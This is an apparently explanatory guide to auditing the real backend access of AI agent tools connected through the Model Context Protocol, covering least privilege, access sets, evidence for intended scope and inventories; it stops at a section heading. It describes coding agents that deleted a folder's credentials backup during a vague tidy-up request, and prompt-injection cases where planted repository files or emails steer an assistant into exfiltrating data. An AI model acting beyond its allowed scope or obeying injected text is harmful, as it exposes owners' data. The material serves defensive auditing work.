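# Auditing the Real Backend Access of AI Agent Tools

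## How agent tools reach backends, and the kinds of access an audit compares

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as write. It acts through tools, which are functions the program offers to the model, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. A tool might read files from a disk, query a customer database, call an online service or run code. Whatever a tool acts on is its backend. In a scope audit, an examiner finds out what each tool can actually reach in its backend and compares that with what the tool's owner meant it to reach. If a tool can reach more than the owner intended, the examiner reports the difference so that the owner can narrow the tool's access.

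The comparison is based on least privilege, a security principle much older than language models, under which a component should hold only the permissions its job requires. The principle is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary program, because a programmer wrote its queries in advance and anyone with the source code can read them. An agent composes its requests at the moment of use, from the user's question and whatever else it has read so far, so nobody can list beforehand what a tool will receive. There are also a great many tools to check: *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

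### From the model's request to the backend

The common standard for connecting agent applications to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a system of hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a coding assistant. It keeps one client for each connection to a server, which is a program that offers tools. A local server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. A remote server runs elsewhere and usually serves many clients over HTTP.

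A hypothetical example shows what happens during a tool call. An online shop runs a refund assistant, and one of the assistant's tools looks things up in the shop's database. The tool's only argument is a string of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for one order.

Before the conversation began, the client sent the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returned a name, a description and an argument schema for each tool. The host combined the definitions from all its servers into one list and gave it to the model. The model now reads the complaint, picks the database tool and writes a request containing the tool's name and an SQL statement. This request is only text, so nothing has happened outside the model yet. The host may show the request to a person before the client sends it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026),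 a page of the protocol's specification, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a call. The client then sends a `tools/call` message to the server. The server extracts the SQL, connects to the database under a role (a database account with its own set of permissions) and runs the statement. It returns the resulting rows as text to the client, which passes them to the model. The model then either answers the customer or makes another call.

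Neither the model nor the request it writes has permissions of its own. The database checks the SQL against the permissions of the role, and the connection need not identify the customer who complained or the model that wrote the statement.

Authority also comes from sources other than the role, such as the account under which the server process runs. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, a survey of internet-facing MCP servers, notes that local servers run under the user's own identity and inherit the user's files and process environment. A local server that only provides weather forecasts can therefore open the user's private documents, whether or not its code ever does. The approval prompt does not change this. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, a study of file access, point out that when a user approves a call, the server process carries it out with the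 account's full file permissions.

Credentials add authority that the account lacks. The refund assistant's server holds a password for the database role, and a server that works with an online service typically holds an API token with scopes, which are named permissions that each authorise a set of operations. A server inside a company network can also connect to internal services that outsiders cannot reach. Padilla counts this network position among the assets at risk, since a server that fetches addresses on request may fetch internal ones.

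A remote server runs under an account that belongs to its operator, so it normally can't reach the user's own files. The more pressing concern is who can call the server. Padilla tested 414 remote servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% had no OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf with a limited token. He could only test servers visible from the public internet, so the figure is weak evidence about servers behind a company's login, and some of the servers without OAuth may offer public data that needs no protection. Still, if a server holds a powerful credential and doesn't check its callers, anyone who finds its address can use that credential through the server.

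The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises messages but doesn't supply access controls. Its specification requires servers to implement those controls and validate their inputs. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, which are optional labels describing how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. One of the specification's sample tools, `execute_sql`, accepts any SQL query as text. Its definition doesn't show which tables a query may touch, because that depends on the credential on the server. Two companies can therefore install the same tool with the same description and give it very different access. For this reason, a scope audit examines the whole integration, which includes the tool and the server process, credential and configuration that connect it to the backend.

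### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Surapani and colleagues observe that in an agent system, the person who requests a task, the component that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that carries out the request may all be different. In the shop, these are the customer, the model, the tool server and the database. This separation brings back an old problem called the confused deputy, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act for them. The customer has no right to read the shop's payroll table, but if the server's role can read it and she can get the model to write the right query, the server will fetch the payroll for her, even though every component is working as designed. Credentials can cause the same problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of servers that accept a token meant for another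 service and forward it unchanged to a backend.

Someone other than the customer may do the inducing. In a prompt injection, text in material that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the notes field of a database record, steers it into actions its user did not ask for. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an incident from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public code repositories on GitHub. When a developer's assistant read one of the files, the text redirected it to call a second tool and take data out of the developer's private repositories. The attack required both the malicious text and the assistant's access to those private repositories.

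Whether that access was excessive depends on what the developer wanted. A developer who used the assistant only on public projects had no reason to connect it to private ones, and an audit would have caught the mismatch. But a developer who regularly worked on both may have intended the assistant to reach both, and then protection had to come from something other than an audit.

It is hard to establish how often such attacks succeed. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, put prompt injection first in the 2026 edition of its list for applications that use language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP also acknowledged that prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams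 work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach the public record. That is plausible, but the small number of public cases cannot confirm it. OWASP's advice applies however often attacks succeed: designers should assume that the model's instructions will at some point fail, and should constrain what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

Harmful calls can also happen without an attacker. A model can misread an ambiguous request or invent a table name that happens to exist. Excess access increases the damage from these mistakes just as it does from attacks.

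### Why a system prompt is not an access boundary

Instructions to a model are not part of a tool's access boundary, though many owners try to limit an agent by telling it what to leave alone. The refund assistant's system prompt, which is the text that the application places ahead of every conversation, might contain the sentence "Read only the orders, payments and refund rules tables." A good model will usually comply, but the application sends that sentence only to the model. The `tools/call` message carries a tool name and arguments, and neither the server nor the database needs to receive the system prompt. If the owner deleted the sentence, the database would still accept the same statements.

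The instruction probably makes a forbidden query less likely, and better models probably reduce the likelihood further, which is reason to keep it. But this improvement is in how models tend to behave on the kinds of input people have tried. A stranger's injected text reaches the model in the same stream of language as the instruction, and Shen and colleagues note that MCP enforces no boundary between instructions and data. An audit therefore has to determine which calls the backend would carry out, regardless of how likely the model is to make them.

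Practitioners agree. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", so the system should enforce the limit instead, by running each query under the permissions of the user the agent is acting for and filtering the results before they reach the model. The 2026 OWASP list, as summarised in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, also warns against relying on system prompts and other hidden text as the sole control on authorisation. These are recommendations, not experiments, but the argument for them rests on the architecture, and anyone can check it by looking at what the messages contain.

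A proposed limit should hold even if the model writes the worst request it can. A database permission passes this test, as does server code that rejects every table but three, provided the code is correct. A policy engine that inspects each tool call and refuses whatever no rule allows also passes. Rittenhouse and Johnson regard this arrangement, known as default-deny, as the most important pattern in agent security. A restriction written into the tool's description fails, as does one in the system prompt, because it relies on the model to comply. Human approval is harder to classify because it operates outside the model but protects the payroll table only if the reviewer reads and understands the SQL in every request, even the fortieth of the day.

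### Five kinds of access

A shop's staff will give different answers when asked what access the refund tool has. Its owner will describe the job it does, the developer will point to the tool definition, the database administrator will print the role's permissions, and an engineer will bring up the logs. They may all be right, since each is describing something different. An audit needs separate terms for these things and a common unit for comparing them. The unit can be a pair made of an operation and a resource, such as "read the orders table" or "update the customers table".

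Suppose the invented shop's database has 40 tables. The owner intends the tool to read 3 of them: orders, payments and refund rules. The developer connected the tool through an existing role that can read all 40 tables and update 12 of them. The database also contains a stored function, a small program kept in the database that other programs can call. This one deletes payment records, and it runs with the rights of the administrator who wrote it, so the role can trigger the deletion without having permission to delete. According to the logs, the assistant has so far read only orders and payments.

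| Kind of access | What it covers | The refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The operations and resources that the owner meant the integration to have for its job | 3 pairs: reads on 3 tables |
| Declared | What the tool's name, description and argument schema state | A description that mentions refund lookups; a schema that accepts any SQL |
| Granted | What the credential, role or account behind the tool formally allows | 52 pairs: reads on 40 tables, updates on 12 |
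| Reachable | Everything that some call, or sequence of calls, can in fact bring about | 53 pairs: the 52 above and one deletion |
| Exercised | What the agent has actually used, according to the logs | 2 pairs: reads on 2 tables |

Excess access is reachable access that lies outside intended access. Treated as sets, it is the difference

Excess = Reachable \ Intended,

that is, every pair in the reachable set that does not also belong to the intended set. All 3 intended pairs are reachable here, so the excess comes to 53 − 3 = 50 pairs: 37 reads, 12 updates and the deletion. How an auditor would establish such figures in a real database is a matter for later.

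Huang and colleagues give the same idea a formal statement for files. Let E(t, a) stand for the effects that tool t produces when someone calls it with arguments a, each effect being a file together with a read or a write. Let Reach(t) be the union of E(t, a) over all the arguments that an adversary can steer. Let B(t; d) be the boundary, meaning the set of effects that the tool's contract and its deployment d justify. The tool then has excess access when

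Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d),

in words, when at least one reachable effect falls outside the boundary. The statement carries over to tables, scopes and network addresses without trouble. A scope audit does take a somewhat larger union than theirs, covering every argument the tool accepts and every sequence of calls, because a model can go wrong with no adversary present.

In Huang and colleagues' notation, d fixes the server version, the launch configuration, the intended workspace and the files present at the start. A tool with no excess access on a developer's test machine may have a great deal in production, where the same code runs with another role against a fuller database. An audit result therefore applies to a particular deployment, not to the product in general. Even within one deployment, the sets describe access at one moment, since access can change during a task.

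The five kinds of access do not all nest inside one another. Exercised access lies within reachable access, because nobody can use what the tool cannot reach. Granted access has no fixed relation to reachable access. In the shop, reachable access is larger than the table permissions suggest because of the stored function. An auditor who checked only the role's permissions would report 49 excess pairs and miss the deletion, which is quite possibly the worst of the 50. Intended access can also exceed reachable access, in which case the tool cannot do its job and the owner should grant more.

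Logs are a poor guide to the access a tool is meant to have. The assistant has not yet used the refund rules table, perhaps because no customer has disputed a decision. An administrator who trimmed the role to match the logs would remove the 50 excess pairs, but also the pair for this table, which the assistant needs.

The figure of 50 also does not measure danger, since it counts a read on a table of shipping zones the same as the deletion of payment records. It depends on the choice of unit, too. If the shop meant the assistant to see only the orders of the customer it is talking to, a role that can read everybody's orders has excess access to most of the rows, but a count by table would treat reading the orders table as fully intended. Surapani and colleagues frame the underlying requirement around the person behind the request: the issue is whether the right principal authorised this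 specific action, within the intended scope and in the current context. Counting by table is convenient, but an auditor should do it only where differences between users do not matter.

### A narrow tool in front of a broad credential

If the developer replaces the refund tool's SQL argument with three fixed queries, which look up an order, a payment or a refund rule by its number, the tool can run only those queries. Reachable access drops to 3 pairs, while granted access stays at 52 because the role hasn't changed. The excess, by the definition above, is now zero.

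Some auditors will find that verdict too lenient, with some reason, because only the server's code keeps the reach narrow. Anyone who takes control of the server, or copies the password from its configuration, can bypass the three queries and use the role directly, including the stored function. All 53 pairs are then available. A much smaller failure could have a similar effect. If the code inserts the order number into the query carelessly, a caller may be able to add further SQL, a flaw known as SQL injection. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting across the 414 servers he tested, including SQL injection.

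An audit should record the tool's excess access and the credential's excess access separately. Measuring only the credential would put the tool with three fixed queries in the same class as the tool that accepts any SQL, although a prompt injection can do far more with free SQL. It would also miss the deletion, which appears nowhere among the role's table permissions. The fixed-query tool has no excess access as deployed, but its role has 49 more pairs than the job requires. The owner should still cut the role down, though this is less urgent than if the model could reach those pairs by writing SQL.

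### Vulnerabilities and excessive agency

A software vulnerability, in the usual sense, is a defect that makes code do something its designers did not intend, and the remedy is a patch. Excess access can exist without a defect. In the original refund tool, the server correctly passes on the SQL it receives, and the database correctly applies the permissions an administrator gave the role. Reducing the role's permissions would fix this, but a patch would not. Some vulnerabilities create no excess access, such as one that lets a malformed request crash the server. Others do, such as SQL injection in a fixed-query tool or a broken check on file paths. Shen and colleagues draw a related distinction in their catalogue, which lists excessive permissions and the confused deputy as separate threats.

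Huang and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which influences the arguments the model passes to a tool, from the effect those arguments have on the server. Better resistance to injection makes it less frequent but does not reduce its effect on the server when it succeeds.

The nearest established term to excess access is "excessive agency", which OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whatever the cause of the malfunction. OWASP uses "vulnerability" more broadly here than the previous paragraphs do. It attributes the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, and often to more than one of them. The 2026 edition keeps the same causes, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the entry rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement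 by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, so Bargury has a commercial interest in emphasising the risk, but this edition did draw on thousands of recorded incidents, whereas earlier ones relied on practitioners' opinion.

Excessive functionality means that a tool offers operations the job does not need. OWASP's example is an assistant that only needs to read documents but uses a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. Another example is a tool that developers tried and abandoned but never disconnected. It should no longer have any access, so everything it can reach is excess. Excessive permissions means that the identity the tool uses has more access than the job needs. For instance, a database account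 may be able to insert, update and delete when the job is only to read, or a tool acting for one user may use a single privileged account that can open every user's files.

Reachable access depends on both the tool's functions and the credential's permissions, and roughly speaking, a call succeeds only where the two overlap. OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises email through a plug-in that can also send messages. An email containing injected instructions could make the assistant forward the mailbox's contents to a stranger. The owner can choose a plug-in with no sending function or connect the existing one with a read-only token. Either change alone prevents sending, but making both is safer because the second still works if the first turns out to be incomplete.

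A scope audit mostly does not cover excessive autonomy, because an integration can have too much autonomy without having any excess access. In the email case, OWASP's remedy is to have the user review each message and press "send". The tool can still send email, but only after the user approves. If the shop gives its assistant a second tool that is intended to pay refunds, a payment of several thousand pounds that no employee has reviewed is still within intended access. An auditor who compares actual access with intended access will find nothing to report, and any objection would be to what the owner intended.

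## Establishing what access was intended

In the refund example, we knew from the start that the owner intended read-only access to three tables. A real auditor often has no such clear statement. The developer who connected the tool may have left the company, and the project ticket may contain only the words "let support look up refunds". Everyday requests to agents are just as vague. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder that held two project files, two pieces of junk and an old backup of login credentials. Only the junk was safe to delete, but the request didn't state this. Four coding agents each deleted a different set of files, and three of them deleted the credentials.

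An auditor with no written baseline also has to guess, but has more time and more evidence than those agents. Some of that evidence deserves much more weight than the rest.

### Ranking the evidence

Huang and colleagues needed to identify an intended boundary for every file tool they tested, and they ranked the evidence for one by strength. Strong evidence includes explicit launch settings, such as a folder named in the server's startup configuration, documented workspace roots, and containment checks, which are code that rejects paths outside a permitted folder. A base-directory constant, a fixed path in the code under which the tool keeps its data, is intermediate evidence because it shows where the developer expected files to go but doesn't enforce anything. Tool names and the working directory in which a server starts another program are weak evidence. For example, a note-taking server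 configured with one folder of notes has a fairly clear scope, whereas a name like `read_build_log` doesn't specify which logs or which folders.

This ranking concerns evidence of intention, not enforcement. If a containment check has a bug that lets some outside paths through, the tool can reach more than it should, but the check is still equally good evidence of what the developer wanted. Likewise, the refund assistant's system prompt can't stop a query, but its sentence naming the three tables may be the shop's best evidence of what the owner intended.

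Documented roots in MCP are folders that the client considers relevant and lists for the server. Model Context Protocol describes them as informational guidance, and the protocol does not require servers to stay inside them. Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated roots in its July release. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but new implementations should not adopt it, and developers should instead pass folders through server configuration, resource addresses or tool parameters. A folder in the server's configuration is more useful to an auditor because it is an explicit launch setting, whereas a folder in a tool parameter is usually written by the model at the moment of the call and is not evidence of what the owner intended.

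An explicit launch setting is strong evidence of what access was intended, but it can mislead. For example, a developer in a hurry might launch a notes server with the user's entire home directory as its root. An auditor who accepted that setting as the intention would find no excess access. The setting shows only what somebody chose, and that choice may be the mistake the auditor is looking for, so the auditor still has to ask whether the job requires that much access.

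Huang and colleagues wrote their ranking for files, but it also applies to other backends. For the refund tool, a database role an administrator created for this tool alone, with three read permissions, would be strong evidence. A constant in the server's code naming a default table would be intermediate evidence, and the tool's name would be weak evidence. The role the developer actually used is hardly evidence at all, because it predates the tool and has its 52 permissions for other purposes.

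### Inferring a boundary from the code

With thousands of servers to screen, Huang and colleagues had to infer boundaries automatically. Their system, MCP-FSD, works through each tool as follows.

1. It reads the launch configuration and extracts the working directory in which the client starts the server, any launch argument that names a root folder, and any environment variable whose value is a path.
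2. It goes through the tool's argument schema and picks out the fields whose type, name or format indicates a path.
3. It examines the source code of the handler, the function that carries out the call, and notes which paths the handler refers to and whether it reads or writes them.
4. It gives a language model the launch folders, the path arguments and the tool's description, and the model drafts a policy, which is a set of permitted path patterns.
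5. It compares the draft with the paths found in the source code. If the draft leaves out something the program needs in order to run, such as a library or a system configuration file, the system adds it.
6. It divides the result into paths the tool may read and write and paths it may only read.

For `git_add`, which stages files for the next commit in a Git repository, the intended access is read and write for everything under the workspace folder and read-only for the program's dependencies. The tool needs write access because staging updates Git's own records inside the repository.

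MCP-FSD then checks that the policy covers the runtime needs it found, that an ordinary call succeeds under the policy, and that some area remains outside the boundary for a planted marker. These checks are good at catching a boundary that is too narrow but much less effective at catching one that is too wide, since a wide policy can pass as long as it leaves any area outside.

An auditor should watch the extension for runtime needs most closely. Suppose a weather server's code opens the user's cloud credentials for no good reason. If the system wrongly classifies that path as a runtime need, it will add the credentials to the boundary, and a later test won't flag the server for reading them. An auditor who borrows the method should therefore ask why the tool needs each item the extension added.

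The accuracy of the inferred boundaries is unknown because Huang and colleagues did not measure it. They acknowledge that a boundary drawn too tightly will flag legitimate access, while a loose one will miss violations. A successful ordinary call doesn't show that a boundary is right, because a tool can work with far more access than its owner wanted. The researchers call for a benchmark of boundaries annotated by experts. They were cautious in their reports to maintainers, citing a mechanism in the source code or a configuration as evidence for 11 of the 13 findings and relying on the scope implied by the tool's contract for only two.

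### Whether the description can serve as the baseline

A tool's description may not match its code, so declared access is a risky baseline, even though the description is already written and the model relies on it when choosing a tool. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often the description and code don't match.

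They treat a tool as a pair, with a description D, which includes the name and schema, and code C. Φ_claim is the functionality that D conveys and Φ_act the functionality that C implements. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the effects on the environment that D discloses and that C produces. The tool is inconsistent when

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim,

in words, when the described function differs from the real one, or when the code has some effect that the description leaves out. A tool that does less than its description advertises is therefore inconsistent, just like a tool that does more.

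The definition yields seven subtypes, four for mismatched functionality and three for undeclared side effects. Shi and colleagues illustrate all seven with variations on a file-search tool. The last column of the table applies the definition of excess access to their examples, assuming the owner meant exactly what the description states.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does | Excess access? |
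|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage | Yes |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files | Searches local files only | No |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file | Yes |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches by name | Unclear, since the description sets no boundary |
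| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the full disk | Not necessarily |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Also opens the folder's permissions to every user | Yes |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the query to a remote server | Yes |

Their detector, DCIChecker, reads source code without running it. It finds the function behind each tool, adds the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then compares all of this with the tool's description. Because a model's answer tends to follow the wording of the question, DCIChecker prompts it once to judge whether the description is consistent with the code and once to judge whether it is inconsistent. If the two answers agree, down to the subtype, the detector accepts them. If they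 differ, it prompts the model again to weigh the two lines of reasoning and decide.

The wording of the question strongly affected the model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues checked 400 real tools by hand, with two authors judging each one and a third researcher settling disagreements. The model caught 47.2% of the inconsistent tools when asked only whether the description was consistent. When asked only whether it was inconsistent, the model caught all of them, but 21.2% of its alarms were false. The full procedure reached 96.0% precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and 97.5% recall, the share of inconsistent tools that it caught. The full procedure needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools. An auditor who only asks a model whether a tool does what its description states should expect to miss many inconsistent tools.

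Shi and colleagues then ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It found that 1,907 tools (9.93%) were inconsistent and that 775 servers (35.0%) had at least one such tool. Of the inconsistent tools, 60.3% came from just 183 servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description, perhaps often because the developer didn't realise that the software kit copies the description from a comment in the code. Those tools have almost no declared access to use as a baseline.

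The recall figure is probably too high for the full collection. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 hand-checked tools, whereas in the full collection it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Of the 200 passed tools in the sample, five were inconsistent. If the same 2.5% holds for all 15,123 tools that it passed, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and caught roughly 83% of the total. This projection rests on only five cases, but it suggests that the true number of inconsistent tools is somewhat above 1,907.

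Still, the 9.93% figure doesn't measure how many tools have excess access. The most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, is overclaiming, where a tool can't do everything in its description and so usually has less access than declared. Undeclared side effects, which are closer to what a scope audit looks for, make up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools.

Overclaiming can't simply be excluded, however, as two of the study's own cases show. In one, a server described a tool as able to "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database", but its code ran any SQL it received, without validation, and committed the changes. Shi and colleagues class this as overclaiming combined with state mutation. Because the description exaggerated a safeguard rather than a capability, the tool had more access than a reader would expect, not less.

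In the other case, the description was "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", and the code uploaded the file to an external service. Shi and colleagues read this as a promise of local conversion, and many users would too. But strictly, "local" describes the file, not where the conversion takes place. A law firm converting confidential contracts would surely want the file to stay on its own machine, while a shop converting its public brochures might not care. The description fits both intentions, so an auditor can't use it to determine which one applies.

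This problem would remain even if every description were accurate. The refund assistant's original tool accepted any SQL. An accurate description of it would match the code and pass DCIChecker, but the tool would still have 50 pairs of excess access. The 9.93% therefore includes tools with no excess access and omits tools with a lot of it. A server's developer writes the description for everyone who might install it, usually without knowing what a particular owner will use it for. An auditor can use declared access as evidence and report a mismatch with the code as a separate finding, but should not treat declared access as the owner's intention.

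### What tool annotations add

MCP also lets a server attach annotations to a tool, which software can read more easily than prose. A March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains the four that describe behaviour. `readOnlyHint` indicates that the tool doesn't modify its environment, `destructiveHint` that its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it, `idempotentHint` that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and `openWorldHint` that the tool deals with outside entities. A client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes and reach the outside world.

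If the values are accurate, a client can skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one, but the protocol does not ensure that they are. A malicious server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and an honest developer can forget to update the flag. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, applies this caveat even to a tool's display title. According to the March post, anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox.

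An auditor can best treat an annotation as a claim to test. If the salaries tool carried `readOnlyHint: true`, the committed changes would contradict it, and the auditor could report the contradiction without knowing what the owner wanted. But even accurate annotations are too coarse to serve as a baseline, because none of the four hints identifies a resource. `readOnlyHint: true` would be equally correct for a tool that reads the payroll table and one that reads the refund rules. The meaning of `openWorldHint` also depends on the deployment, since "outside" may mean beyond the machine or beyond the company's network. A missing annotation is no evidence of intention, because the protocol sets the pessimistic default without anyone having made a decision about the tool.

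### How well models infer least privilege

Huang and colleagues left the first draft of each boundary to a language model. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for an agent working in a terminal. Before doing anything, the model sees the task and the environment and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task. Programs then test whether an agent can finish the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

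Yan and colleagues found that frontier models often left out permissions that the task required while also granting access that was unused or sensitive. Instructing a model to be stricter or more generous may therefore not correct both faults. More reasoning before the answer didn't solve the problem either. Each model failed more consistently in its own way, writing either broad policies that exposed sensitive files or tight ones that broke the task.

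Yan and colleagues attribute the problem to requiring the model to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer. In their two-stage method, the model first simulates the task step by step and lists whatever it might need, then checks whether the task requires each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. MCP-FSD's extension for runtime needs is similar to the listing stage, but MCP-FSD has no comparable review that removes entries. Adding one would be sensible when using the method in an audit.

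These results date from May 2026, and models have improved since. Training aimed at the problem also helps. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) describes a satellite-imagery task in which an agent hands parts of its work to subagents and decides what each may access. The untrained model gave the image analyst an entire folder and search tools. The trained model granted only two image files and a metadata file, and it completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained model completed four. This is a single scenario, but it shows that narrower access need not reduce success.

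An answer that differs from the reviewers' isn't always wrong, either. Xu (2026) points out in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* that some tasks have several equally minimal grants. No model can tell from the task alone which of them the owner would prefer.

An auditor can check a draft by experiment as well as by reading it. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a system that removes one requested permission at a time, reruns the coding task and flags the permission if the task still succeeds. This can go wrong in the same way as trimming permissions to match the logs. If none of the replayed complaints disputes a refund decision, the refund rules table will look unnecessary. The result depends on which tasks are run, so somebody who knows the job has to choose them.

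### The register of intended access

An objection to all this is that if nobody wrote down what access was intended, the auditor has to infer it, and the excess the audit reports depends on that guess. One auditor might decide that a refund tool needs the customers table to identify the customer, and report 49 excess pairs. A colleague who disagrees would report 50 for the same systems.

The objection is right about borderline cases, but it has less force against gross ones. An auditor who can't pin down the intention can often bracket it, between the narrowest access that would let the tool do its job and the widest that anyone could plausibly have meant. Then

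Reachable \ Widest ⊆ Excess ⊆ Reachable \ Narrowest.

In the shop example, the narrowest interpretation of the intended access allows only the three reads. Suppose the widest also allows reads on the customers and shipping tables and an update on the orders table, so that the assistant can mark an order as disputed. That makes six pairs, all of them reachable, so the excess is between 53 − 6 = 47 and 53 − 3 = 50 pairs. The 47 include the deletion of payment records, because no reasonable account of a refund lookup includes it. The auditor can report that deletion before the owner decides whether the three additional pairs were intended.

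The auditor can gather evidence and a model can draft a boundary, but only the owner has the authority to decide what the shop's assistant should do. To answer the objection, the owner therefore signs a register of intended access, with one entry for each integration. The decision may still be unwise, but the auditor can compare the tool with a decision that the owner made and can explain, and anyone who disagrees knows whom to ask.

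Each entry in the register has to be specific enough to test. Like the permissions in *Aletheia*, it should be tied to a concrete resource, such as a particular folder, program or network destination, so that the same words mean the same thing in every run. An entry also has to cover more than the obvious backend. The refund server exists to query a database, but it runs on a machine that also has files and a network connection. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents working under restrictions, sets its policies along three axes that can serve as a checklist: outgoing network connections, the file system and system privileges. A filled-in entry for the refund tool might look like this.

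| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Integration | Refund lookup tool in production, with the server version, launch configuration and name of the database role (never the password) |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Job | Answer customers' questions about charges and refunds |
| Intended access | Read orders, to find the purchase; read payments, to see what the customer paid; read refund rules, to explain a decision |
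| Limits on rows | Only the orders and payments of the customer in the conversation; all refund rules |
| Files, network, privileges | Read its own program files and configuration; connect only to the shop's database; run under an ordinary account |
| Ruled out | All changes to data; all stored functions; the customers table |
| Evidence | System prompt, project ticket, interview with the owner |
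| Approval | Name, signature and date |
| Next review | When the job, server version, role or table structure changes, and after six months at the latest |

The reasons next to each permission are partly for the owner's benefit. A head of customer support may not know what a table called `txn_hist_2` contains and will sign almost anything that looks technical, but someone who knows the job can judge "Read payments, to see what the customer paid". The line for rows may raise a question that nobody in the shop has asked. The line for exclusions records that the owner considered access to the customers table and refused it, which a bare list of permissions would not show.

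Huang and colleagues propose adding a field to MCP, `fs_scope`, in which a server would list the files each tool needs to read and write. A client could then show the list to the user and enforce it. This would make declared access much easier to compare with a register. The register would still be needed, because the server's developer would fill in the field, and Huang and colleagues note that inferred policies would need review against the needs of the deployment.

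A signed register can still be wrong if a busy owner approves whatever the auditor has drafted, since it then records only the auditor's guess. This is less likely if the auditor asks about the disputed pairs one by one instead of presenting a finished list. The owner should also sign before the auditor measures anything. An owner who first sees the register alongside a report of 50 excess pairs can clear them all by declaring that the tool was meant to have them. Any later widening of the intended access should be recorded with its own date and reason.

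## Methods for finding what a tool can reach

Once the owner has signed the register, the auditor can start measuring reachable access. Auditors use four sources of evidence, usually in this order: an inventory of tools and credentials, the configurations and grants behind them, the server's code, and tests that call the tool and record what happens. This order saves work because the inventory lists what to examine, and the grants and code show which access is worth testing. Auditors have to choose what to test because a tool that accepts free text has an unlimited number of possible calls.

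### The inventory

An inventory starts with the host's configuration file. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that a local server's entry contains its launch command and arguments, and sometimes environment variables holding credentials, while a remote server may need only an address. The auditor lists every server and credential, then sends each server a `tools/list` request. The host's display is a poor substitute for this request because some hosts show only server names and connection status. Li and Gao also found that hosts would invoke a tool that no longer existed but still appeared in the conversation history, so the auditor should search the logs for tool names missing from the returned list.

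The inventory exposes forgotten integrations, which count as findings if nobody can name their owner. It also shows how much else an owner installed to get the one function they wanted. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a public registry and got 195 of them to start. Half of those 195 offered at least eight tools, and one offered 300. Of the 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations describing their behaviour.

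A list of tools shows only declared access. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of a Cisco scanner that reads only the advertised list. The scanner flagged 15.9% of sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of sessions that counted as clean, which is no better than chance. It was looking for malicious tampering, not excess access, but the same limitation applies to both because somebody can change what the code does without changing the list.

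Inventories also go out of date, and checking only the servers that have changed most doesn't solve this. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. Re-auditing the 5% that had changed most in the past would have caught only about a tenth of the servers whose descriptions later changed, partly because many of those servers were new.

### Configurations and grants

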